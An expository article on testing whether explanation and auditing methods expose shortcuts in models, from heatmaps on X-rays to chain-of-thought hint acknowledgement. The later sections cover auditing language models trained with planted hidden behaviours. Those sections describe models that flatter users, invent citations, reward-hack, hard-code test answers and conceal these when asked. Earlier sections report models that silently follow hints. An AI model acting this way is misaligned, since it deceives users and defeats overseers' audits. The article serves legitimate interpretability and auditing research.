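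Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. This difference doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 became more likely to acknowledge hints, because Young's hints were more explicit, the criterion for acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have been updated.

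The criterion alone makes a large difference. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in several ways. One procedure searched for telltale phrases and left the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. In another, a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the answer depended on the hint according to the chain of thought. Overall acknowledgement was 82.6% by the first procedure and 69.7% by the second, but the gap was much wider for some hints:

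| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Single judge |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

A chain of thought can mention the professor and then argue for B on other grounds, as though the opinion had made no difference. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the stricter judge may not. The choice of method also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by the phrase search and seventh by the judge. A bare mention is still a useful clue for someone looking for shortcuts, but they could dismiss the hint if the explanation plays it down.

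A hint stated outright in the question may also be the easiest to acknowledge. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their political leanings. They either summarised the preference directly or left the model to infer it from material such as emails, and they put this information either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. All 15 models said less often that they were tailoring the answer when they had to infer the preference, and also when the information came through a tool.

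They also calculated how often a model follows the preference without saying so:

$$\text{silent rate} = \text{share of answers that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those that say so})$$

The silent rate is the share of all answers that follow the preference without mentioning it. If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those mention it, the silent rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. In every model, the silent rate was higher for tool results than for user messages, by 3 to 21 percentage points. This matters for AI agents, which get much of their information from tools.

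Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out the hint does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful. A short text can't include everything that influenced an answer, so it may be accurate but incomplete. They took chains of thought that a model had written after seeing the hint but that did not mention it, and gave them back to the model with the original question, without the hint. This made the hinted answer more likely, so the text carried part of the hint's influence and was not merely made up afterwards.

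They also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations acknowledged the hint rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. Some of this rise could come from errors by the language model they used as a judge, which had a precision of only 36% against their own annotations. If a judge wrongly flagged one explanation in ten, it would flag at least one of 16 about 81% of the time.

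An explanation that omits a shortcut fails to reveal it, whether the explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete. The distinction is fair, but it makes little difference to someone looking for a shortcut.

Like the retention rate, the acknowledgement rate measures only recall, so a model that claimed to have relied on every hint would score 100%. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore also includes cases where the model would give the hinted answer without the hint. The model must say whether removing the hint would change its answer, and can be wrong by answering either yes or no.

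They also question how far results with hints apply to other behaviour. They cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with hints, but by only 2 points on more general questions. They propose starting instead from unexpected behaviour that nobody planted. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses because the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

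Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such edits to test three tools that describe a model's internal activity, mostly in words. Another language model predicted whether each edit would change the behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually described both the feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. In the cases where the edit did change the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly stated a causal link between the two only 0.6% of the time.

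## Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

In a decoy test, the researchers know what the shortcut is, which images contain it and where it appears. A developer checking an ordinary model knows none of this. If they suspect that the model relies on a hospital tag, they can test this by choosing X-rays with the tag and checking whether the heatmaps highlight it. Discovering a shortcut they don't suspect is harder. They have to look at an image that happens to contain it, request the explanation for the class it is tied to, and realise that the highlighted feature should not matter. Otherwise, they have to notice something odd in the explanations of images without it.

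Zhou et al. and Bastings et al. measured how much importance each method gave to a decoy whose location they knew. This tests whether a method can confirm a known shortcut, but a method that does well can still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

### Confirmation and discovery on the same networks

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested both uses. Their example is an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

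They used their tag, stripe and blur decoys to train networks on three tasks: assigning a child's hand X-ray to one of five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They used the spurious score to select networks that relied on a decoy and normal networks that ignored all three decoys.

To test four attribution methods, they compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones should score close to 0. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

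- **Known-signal detection** compares a reliant network's heatmap for an image with the decoy to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the decoy. A high score means that the method can confirm the shortcut.
- **Cause for concern** compares a reliant and a normal network's heatmaps for an image without the decoy. Despite the name, a high score is bad, because similar heatmaps give the developer no reason to worry.
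- **False alarm** compares the two networks' heatmaps for an image with the decoy. A high score is bad here too, because a network that ignores the decoy then looks like one that relies on it. A variant compares the normal network's heatmap to the ideal one.

The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Comparison | Better if | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
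|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | high | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, Guided Backpropagation most clearly, but they also highlighted it when the network ignored it. With the gradient method, the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal was 0.65 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the normal network, a small difference for a developer to base a judgment on.

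On dog photographs, the difference nearly disappeared. The gradient method scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that didn't, so its false alarms were slightly stronger than its correct detections. The other three methods scored higher for the reliant networks, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. Even if some of the normal networks responded faintly to the tag, their heatmaps should not have been as centred on it as those of the reliant networks.

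With the blur, the methods failed even at confirmation. Similarity to the ideal heatmap was between 0.13 and 0.21 for hand X-rays and no higher than 0.35 in any task. The size of this failure is uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### Clean images and the missing comparison

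Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. Guided Backpropagation's score of 0.75 supports this, since its heatmaps for clean X-rays barely changed when the network relied on the tag. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, so their heatmaps did differ between the two kinds of network.

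That difference might still be useless, because two normal networks trained from different starting weights can also produce different heatmaps. The paper's tables don't report how similar those heatmaps would be. If their similarity were also about 0.37, the difference between reliant and normal networks would carry no information about the tag. A developer also usually has only one network, so they would have to recognise its heatmaps as odd without a normal network's heatmaps for comparison.

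### Concepts and influential training images

Concept activation requires the user to name a concept, so it can only confirm a shortcut the user already suspects. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used six concepts that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and certain finger joints, and added the decoys. The scores for the tag and the stripes differed significantly between reliant and normal networks, but those for the blur did not. The method also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

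When the researchers compared only the six medical concepts, they found no significant difference between reliant and normal networks for any decoy. A developer who tested the wrist and finger joints but never thought to test the tag would have seen nothing unusual.

One remedy is to let a program propose the concepts. A method called ACE does this by dividing images into segments and treating groups of similar segments as concepts. But when Adebayo and colleagues tried standard segmentation programs on the altered images, the programs isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

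Influence functions were the only method to respond to all three decoys. When the network relied on a decoy, more of the top-ranked training images for a test image with that decoy also had it. But the user has to choose a test image with the decoy and then notice what the top-ranked training images have in common.

A common quality check for this kind of explanation measures how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, on the theory that a good explanation should point to similar cases. Every training image with the tag belongs to one class, so a network's reliance on the tag raises this score. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the higher score could give users false confidence in a defective network.

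### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. The median ratings were:

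| What participants saw | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Reliant model, uninformed | Reliant model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not clearly reject the model that relied on the shortcut, whichever method they used. Heatmaps and concept scores may have made them a little more cautious, since they rated the model 3, compared with 4 among people who saw only predictions. But 3 is a neutral rating, and an engineer who feels neutral about a defective model may well deploy it.

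Among participants who had been warned about spurious signals, only those who saw concept scores rejected the model that relied on the shortcut. The heatmaps highlighted the tags well by the similarity measure, yet warned participants who saw them still gave the model a 3. Perhaps a score labelled with the decoy's name is easier to act on than a highlighted region of an image. But the ratings measure willingness to recommend the model, so they don't show how many participants identified the shortcut.

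An earlier experiment had a much more encouraging result. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier deliberately trained to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky otherwise. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 people mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 trusted the classifier.

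The task was easier, though, because nearly half of the participants had already thought of snow and needed the explanations only to confirm their guess. The snow rule also decided every prediction, so it did not matter which pictures people looked at. Participants judged only a bad classifier, so the experiment did not test whether LIME would also have made them distrust a good one.

### How many explanations a person has to read

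Most real shortcuts affect only some of the data, but Idahl and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that evaluations usually show people only examples that contain the planted fault. In practice, someone has to choose which explanations to read without knowing which examples contain the fault.

Their "movie" decoy occurs in fewer than 3.3% of sentences, and an explanation can reveal that the model relies on the word only if the sentence contains it. An explanation of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" can therefore reveal the shortcut, but even a perfectly faithful explanation of "it's a charming and often affecting journey" can't.

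If a share *c* of the examples contain the shortcut, the chance that *n* randomly chosen examples include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-c)^n$$

With *c* = 0.033 and *n* = 20, the chance of missing the decoy altogether is 0.967<sup>20</sup>, or about 51%. A developer who read 20 explanations would be about as likely as not to see no trace of it. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Share of examples with the shortcut | Chance that 20 examples all lack it | Examples needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
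|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 3.3% | 51% | 90 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The source tag that the horse classifier relied on was in about a fifth of the horse pictures, so anyone who looked through a couple of dozen horse heatmaps was likely to come across it. Few developers would read 299 explanations, let alone 2,995, especially if a radiologist had to examine each one.

These figures are also optimistic because they assume that one example is enough to make a reader suspect a shortcut. "Movie" is an unremarkable word in a film review, so a reader might need to see it highlighted three times. A 95% chance of seeing three examples requires about 190 explanations. If the method highlighted the word in only half of the sentences that contain it, a 95% chance of seeing even one example would require about 180.

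### Sorting explanations by computer

Idahl and colleagues suggest summarising explanations, for example by clustering, so that a person does not have to read them one at a time. The best-known version is the program with which Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padding shortcut for aeroplanes, called Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
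2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group heatmaps that highlight similar places.
4. Estimate from the results how many clearly separate groups there are, and show those few groups to a person.

The computer groups all the explanations by similarity, so a rare shortcut can form its own group. Nobody has to name the shortcut beforehand, but a person still has to inspect each group to recognise a shortcut.

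SpRAy compares heatmaps by position, which limits what it can find. It split the source tag into two groups, one for portrait images and one for landscape images. A watermark that could appear anywhere in the image might not form a group at all.

Colour is another problem, since an object's colour occupies the same pixels as the object itself. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), researchers created a shortcut by tinting some of the handwritten digits in the training data. Colouring all the test digits confused the resulting models, but SpRAy did not detect the shortcut in some of these models.

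Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to sort training images by whether they contained a misleading feature. It struggled with complex features and when very few images broke the link between the feature and the label. The second problem matters because a nearly perfect correlation makes a model more likely to use a shortcut. If almost every image in a class has the feature, almost every heatmap highlights it, leaving little contrast for a clustering program to find.

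Newer methods can also describe the shortcut in words. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) masked short stretches of each recording to find which ones affected the classifier's output, and kept the most important tenth. Six audio-language models generated descriptions of these fragments. A text model then condensed the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into a few recurring concepts, and kept only those with support from at least three of the six models.

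They tested this on five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings of the target sound that also contained the companion sound, and another on recordings without it. Four of the five classifiers trained with the companion sound did significantly worse when it was absent, which the researchers took as evidence of a shortcut:

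| Target and companion sound | Score with companion | Score without companion | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | laughter, applause |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | speaking, water splashing |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

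The method named three of the four shortcuts and did not mention a clock for the classifier that had not learned to use one. For wind, it reported only a "continuous sound", which a person would have to identify by listening. It is also less certain that the bird classifier relied on wind. The classifier trained without wind scored 0.08 higher on the windy recordings too, so those recordings may have been easier, which could account for almost half of the drop.

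This is good evidence that a method can find a shortcut without a hint from the user. However, every training recording of the target sound contained the companion sound, so the sampling problem did not arise. With 30 recordings per class, a cue present in 3.3% of recordings would appear about once, too rarely to become a recurring concept.

Some of the other reports are hard to interpret. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the reported concepts included "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". Bolaños and colleagues explain "explosion" as a burst of applause mistaken for an explosion, and "beep" as music that their editing had cut short. They count "crowd noise" and "beep" as examples of unexpected shortcuts that the method can discover. But they did not test whether the classifier used either sound, so both remain suspicions for a developer to check.

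### Starting from the model's features or from the data

Another way to avoid the sampling problem is to search the network's internal features instead of its decisions. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) examined the five features that mattered most to a network for each of 232 classes of photograph. Crowd workers saw the five images that activated each feature most strongly, with heatmaps, and judged whether the feature was part of the object. They classified 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious.

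Because images are chosen by activation, the worker sees even a rare cue if it is among the top five features for its class. The paper warns that this approach may miss signals with no location in the image, such as a person's gender. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) removes the human judges. It maps how concepts inside an image network feed into each other, then looks for concepts that the network uses for a class but rarely accompany that class in unbiased data. The results include examples for freight cars and hummingbirds, but someone still has to decide what counts as unbiased data.

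For text, UNMASK has a language model propose the candidates, and this step made a large difference in a comparison by Ravuru and Srivastava. On the toxic comments, UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight identity groups. A simpler search for the single words most strongly associated with a label covered none, because its top ten words were all insults.

UNMASK can only find patterns that someone could write as a line of code, which rules out shortcuts based on topic or style. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran its search on a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one part of the collection, none of the 95 candidate patterns had a significant link with people's preferences. They note that they can't tell from this result whether there was no surface pattern to find or there was one that their code couldn't express.

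### Information that people cannot see

Explanations may contain more evidence of a shortcut than people notice. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human reader with a second classifier, used to predict from a single explanation whether the network being explained relied on a decoy.

For each decoy, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. The decoys were a small square, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then classified the explanations of the remaining 30 of each kind, using new images. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

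With integrated gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and 99% to 100% of the time on rendered three-dimensional scenes. Surprisingly, it was also right at least 98% of the time on three-dimensional scenes that had no decoy and belonged to classes unconnected with the decoy, although the heatmaps showed nothing obvious to a human observer. On the corresponding flat-shape images, it was right only 59% to 69% of the time.

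This suggests that the weakly similar heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' clean-image comparison may have contained information about the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the three similarity measures. In one test, pure-noise heatmaps scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, compared with 1.000 for a perfect heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two images of random noise, so the measure seems to depend heavily on how the heatmaps are prepared. A score of 0.65 therefore means little unless the researcher also reports what a useless method would score under the same conditions.

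The second classifier, however, can't be used to discover unknown shortcuts. It learned from 70 networks that relied on the decoy it had to detect, and a developer could only create such networks if they already knew the shortcut. It also only labels a network "reliant" or "normal", without identifying the feature. Training with a decoy might alter a network's heatmaps in some general way that is unrelated to the decoy's location. The experiment shows that the explanations of reliant networks differ detectably from those of normal ones, but how to use those differences to warn of an unknown shortcut is still unsolved.

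### Tracing a mistake back to the training images

A heatmap of a test image can't highlight something the image doesn't contain. This matters when a model fails because its shortcut is missing, as the cancer detector would at a clinic without timestamps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (October 2025) instead highlights parts of the training images.

The method compares two gradients. For any image, the gradient of the error with respect to the network's weights gives the direction in which training on that image would change the network. If $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ are these gradients for a test image and a training image, their similarity is

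$$S = \cos(g_{\text{test}}, g_{\text{train}})$$

A value of *S* near 1 means that training on one image would also help with the other, and a negative value means that it would hurt. After finding the training images with the most extreme values, the method calculates how *S* changes with each of their pixels. This produces a heatmap of each training image that is specific to the test image.

Bacha and George, who developed the method, tested it on a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. They put a red square in the corner of the sheep training images but left the test images unchanged. The network then often misclassified sheep as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which would suggest that the network had used the relevant part of the image but misclassified the animal. The new method pointed to a training image of a sheep with the red square, and its heatmap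 highlighted the square.

A separate test on small photographs checked whether the highlighted pixels affect what a network learns. The researchers kept only the top 20% of a training image's pixels, took one further training step on that image, and measured the error on the related test image. The error fell by 0.08 on average, but it rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% instead.

The developer in this example only needs a mistake to investigate, and the method picks out the relevant training images from the whole collection. This works even if the developer does not suspect the square and has not found a test image that contains it. They still have to recognise the shortcut as a problem when they see it, which is easy for a red square but would be hard for a slight blur.

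The method also works only if the shortcut causes mistakes in the test set. If the test images had come from the same source as the training images, the shortcut would have worked on them too, and there would have been no such mistakes to trace. A developer would therefore need images from a source where the shortcut fails, such as another hospital.

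## Whether decoy results carry over to natural shortcuts

Decoy tests are useful only if their results carry over to shortcuts that nobody planted. People infer that a method that misses an easy decoy will also miss natural shortcuts, which are harder to find, and that a method that finds a decoy will find natural shortcuts too. The first inference is safer, but it has exceptions.

### When a method misses a decoy

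The argument that a method that fails on decoys will also fail on natural shortcuts assumes that decoys are easier to detect. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment with birds, the decoy clearly was easier, because only the artefact predicted the label. SHAP, the best of the five methods, still put only 69% of its attribution in the right region. It is unlikely to do better on a fainter artefact that competes with real evidence.

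But a decoy that is easy in these respects could still distort the explanation if it is made from invented tokens. Bastings and colleagues found some evidence that unfamiliar symbols can make explanations less accurate. LIME hides words by replacing them with a stand-in, and for BERT they tried two: a token for unknown words, which appeared in the data used to train BERT on the task, and a mask token, which did not. On film-review sentences with the token-in-context decoy, LIME's precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. They suspect that familiarity explains the difference, although the gap was small on most of the other tasks.

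The oddity of the decoys can't explain every failure. In the beer-review test, the decoys were the words "the" and "a", and attention weights still barely highlighted them. The watermarks and blurs on the bird photographs resemble ones that occur by accident in real datasets. Those experiments were unnatural in another way, because the labels were random and so nothing about the beer or birds helped the networks predict them. But when Zhou and colleagues made the birds predictive again, SHAP still tracked only the watermark.

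A method can also fail with one model and configuration but work with another. The gradient method found only about half of the tokens in two-token decoys for the LSTM, but it was nearly perfect for BERT. It was the best method for BERT, but a developer who had tested it only on an LSTM would have rejected it.

A failure on a decoy proves that a method can miss a feature on which a model relies almost exclusively, though it doesn't prove that the method will miss every natural shortcut. This gives developers enough reason to stop treating a clean heatmap as reassurance.

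### When a method finds a decoy

If a method detects a decoy, concluding that it will also detect natural shortcuts requires a stronger assumption, that natural shortcuts resemble the decoy in every way that affects the method. They can differ from it in at least four ways.

Natural shortcuts can be much weaker than decoys. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a classifier that sorts clinical notes about chest X-rays into "finding" and "no finding". Notes about healthy patients often mention the examination, while the others name a disease, so the classifier learned to associate the phrase "chest examination" with "no finding". Adding this phrase to every note raised the classifier's accuracy on "no finding" notes by 2.1% and lowered it on "finding" notes by 2.2%.

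If these are percentage points and the two classes are equally common, the phrase switched only about 4% of the notes labeled "finding" to "no finding". That corresponds to a spurious score of roughly 0.04. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as normal if it scored below 0.1, so by their standard this classifier has no shortcut. Yet it assigned "no finding" to a sentence stating that both the chest examination and the radiograph showed signs of disease.

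A natural cue can also be spread over many features. Water in a photograph has no fixed position, shape or colour, so a method's success with a tag in a corner is little evidence that it would identify water. Tags, stripes and squares also imitate accidents of data collection, but the link between waterbirds and water is not such an accident. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that whether the water is a shortcut depends on the task. If the developer wanted to classify habitats, the water would be the right evidence and the bird would be the shortcut.

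In most real cases, the model learns relevant features as well as the shortcut. According to the same survey, models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, and very large models may memorise the training examples that lack the shortcut. A real network could therefore combine a shortcut, some relevant features and some memorised examples. A decoy experiment with fully random labels is designed to leave the model no relevant features to learn.

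Finally, *ExSum* (2022) points out that natural datasets can contain many spurious correlations, such as between "not" and contradiction in language inference, or between exclamation marks and positive reviews. If two cues are redundant, a method that hides one at a time may miss both. Zhou and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed this problem because each network had only one decoy.

A method's success on a decoy is evidence only about shortcuts similar to the one the researchers planted, but one verified failure is enough to refute the claim that the method reliably finds shortcuts.

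### Testing a series of decoys

Detecting one decoy shows only that an explanation method works at that decoy's strength, visibility and complexity. Researchers can plant a series of decoys that differ in these properties to find where the method stops working.

If a method finds a watermark in 15-point type, usually finds it at 11 points and misses it at 7, a developer knows not to rely on it for small marks. If it finds all three equally well, the developer has some reason to expect it to find a slightly smaller one. Varying the complexity of the decoy is useful for the same reason. The methods that found single tokens perfectly but lost much of their precision on tokens in context would have looked dependable if tested only on single tokens.

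A series can also help the developer tell whether a method misses a decoy because it is hard to detect or because it is odd. If the method misses an invented token but finds an ordinary word with the same coverage and productivity, the token's oddity probably caused the miss. If it misses both, the developer should look for another cause.

The effect of a change can be hard to predict. Zhou and colleagues note that LIME might miss a faint artefact because the program that divides the image into patches does not pick it up, while the same artefact might produce sharper gradients. They also suggest a control, such as a white border on randomly chosen images. The border carries no information about the label, so its share of the attribution should fall towards zero as the network becomes more accurate.

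The drawback is that this takes a lot of training. Zhou and colleagues trained 320 networks for their image experiments, mostly changing one property at a time. Combining five levels each of strength, visibility and legitimate evidence would give 125 combinations for a single kind of decoy. Zhou and colleagues also propose making decoys more realistic with programs that fill in parts of images or predict missing words. These decoys would be closer to natural shortcuts, but researchers might find it harder to identify exactly which pixels or words they had changed.

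### Natural shortcuts with a known answer

Researchers have documented some shortcuts that arose by accident. These make useful intermediate tests because nobody designed them to be easy to detect, and models learn them from ordinary data along with valid evidence.

The best-known natural shortcuts in text come from language inference, where models treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another, and negation as a sign of contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava rediscovered both with their method, UNMASK. They also report that in the MNLI dataset, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for sentence pairs that contain "never". If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, then about 59% of the pairs with it are. Natural cues can therefore be much weaker than Bastings and colleagues' decoys, which determined the label every time.

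Other evidence for these shortcuts doesn't depend on UNMASK's edits. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained classifiers on data balanced for the patterns they had confirmed. Accuracy rose by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a test set that McCoy and colleagues built to expose reliance on shared words.

A particular model may not use a shortcut that has been documented in other models. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained copies of BERT on the same data, but the copies performed very differently on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. RoBERTa made little use of some negation patterns that BERT relied on. Researchers therefore have to verify that each model uses the shortcut, just as they verify that a model has adopted a decoy.

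Even in a well-known case, researchers may not have verified that the model relies on the shortcut. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) states that heatmaps in Zech and colleagues' study showed that a pneumonia model had learned to detect a metal token instead of lung disease, but the network behind those heatmaps had been trained to identify the hospital. A researcher who assumed that a pneumonia network relied on the token could mark a faithful heatmap as wrong.

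The coloured patches in skin-lesion images are a better test. They appear only on benign images, so they are almost as clean a cue as a decoy. A developer can check whether a network relies on them by pasting a patch next to a malignant lesion. Many benign images have no patch, so the network has to classify those using something else, which makes the task more natural than one in which every image has a decoy.

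Ghitu and colleagues compared methods for training models not to use shortcuts, testing them on both artificial decoys and real datasets. Their own method did best on all the datasets, so in that study the main result carried over from decoys to real data. This is encouraging, but the methods suppressed shortcuts that somebody had already marked, which is a different task from finding them.

Documented shortcuts have other weaknesses as tests. They are few, so researchers can tune a method to them without noticing. As with UNMASK, a language model that proposes candidate shortcuts may already have read about them, and the tests measure only recall.

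### Language models with a planted behaviour

The same question has come up for large language models. Researchers train a model, called a model organism, to behave in an unusual way that is hard to notice in ordinary use, then score auditing methods by whether they uncover the behaviour. This behaviour serves as the decoy. It need not be a shortcut, but researchers again know part of the answer because they planted it.

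An early example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), in which human teams investigated a model with a planted objective of exploiting the system that rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The test used only one model, and people who know the answer can't repeat it.

*AuditBench* has 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model also had one of two kinds of further training that made it less likely to admit the behaviour when asked.

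An AI agent replaced the human teams. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool. Some of the results were:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text continuations from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
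| Chat, plus many simulated user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote the varied inputs. When the agent wrote them itself, the same techniques did no better than chat. Tools that read or change a model's internal activations helped mainly with models trained on documents, and only if those models had the weaker of the two kinds of further training. For those models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.

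How a behaviour got into the model mattered as much as the tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone. A researcher who had tested only the easiest group would have recommended tools that were useless or harmful on the others.

The scoring rewards finding the behaviour more than avoiding false alarms, because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the original model already had quirks, so a guess scored as wrong might describe a real behaviour that nobody planted.

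Some agents failed much as people did earlier, when they saw a highlighted feature but didn't recognise the shortcut. One model wrote code that merely returned the expected answers to test cases. A tool that splits activations into nameable features found a feature related to the input and output formats of programming problems. The agents had this clue, but they usually asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

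### Traces that make planted behaviours easy to find

A method might succeed on a model organism only because its training left an unusually clear trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 models with a variety of planted behaviours and false beliefs. They gave each model and its original version 10,000 random passages of web text that had nothing to do with the planted topic. For each of the first five positions *j* in a passage, they then averaged the difference in internal activations:

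$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{trained}}_{j}(x_n) - h^{\text{original}}_{j}(x_n)\right)$$

Here $x_n$ is a passage, *h* is the activation in the middle layer and *N* is 10,000. Translating this average into words often revealed the planted topic directly. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". If training had affected the model only when the topic came up, the average should have contained little about it.

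An AI agent with access to these differences correctly identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, after at most five questions. An agent without them succeeded for only 39%, though it could ask 50 questions. The first agent did less well on the details, reaching one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about one topic can reduce its errors by always favouring that topic. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's values. The models then became worse at predicting their special training data, but two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if they had overfitted. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left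 few or no readable traces.

A behaviour that a model picks up during broad training would therefore probably be harder to find this way. The traces don't explain all the successes in *AuditBench*, since its most effective tools used only the models' inputs and outputs. But they are a good reason to doubt that tools that read activations would work as well on natural behaviours.

Minder and colleagues tested mixing unrelated web text into the training data as a remedy. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially one of the three, so some of the drop in detection may have come from weaker learning rather than more realistic training.

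Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with a given behaviour showed it about equally often. They also checked that an investigator could rarely guess the behaviour from ordinary outputs, and excluded a group of models that failed this check.

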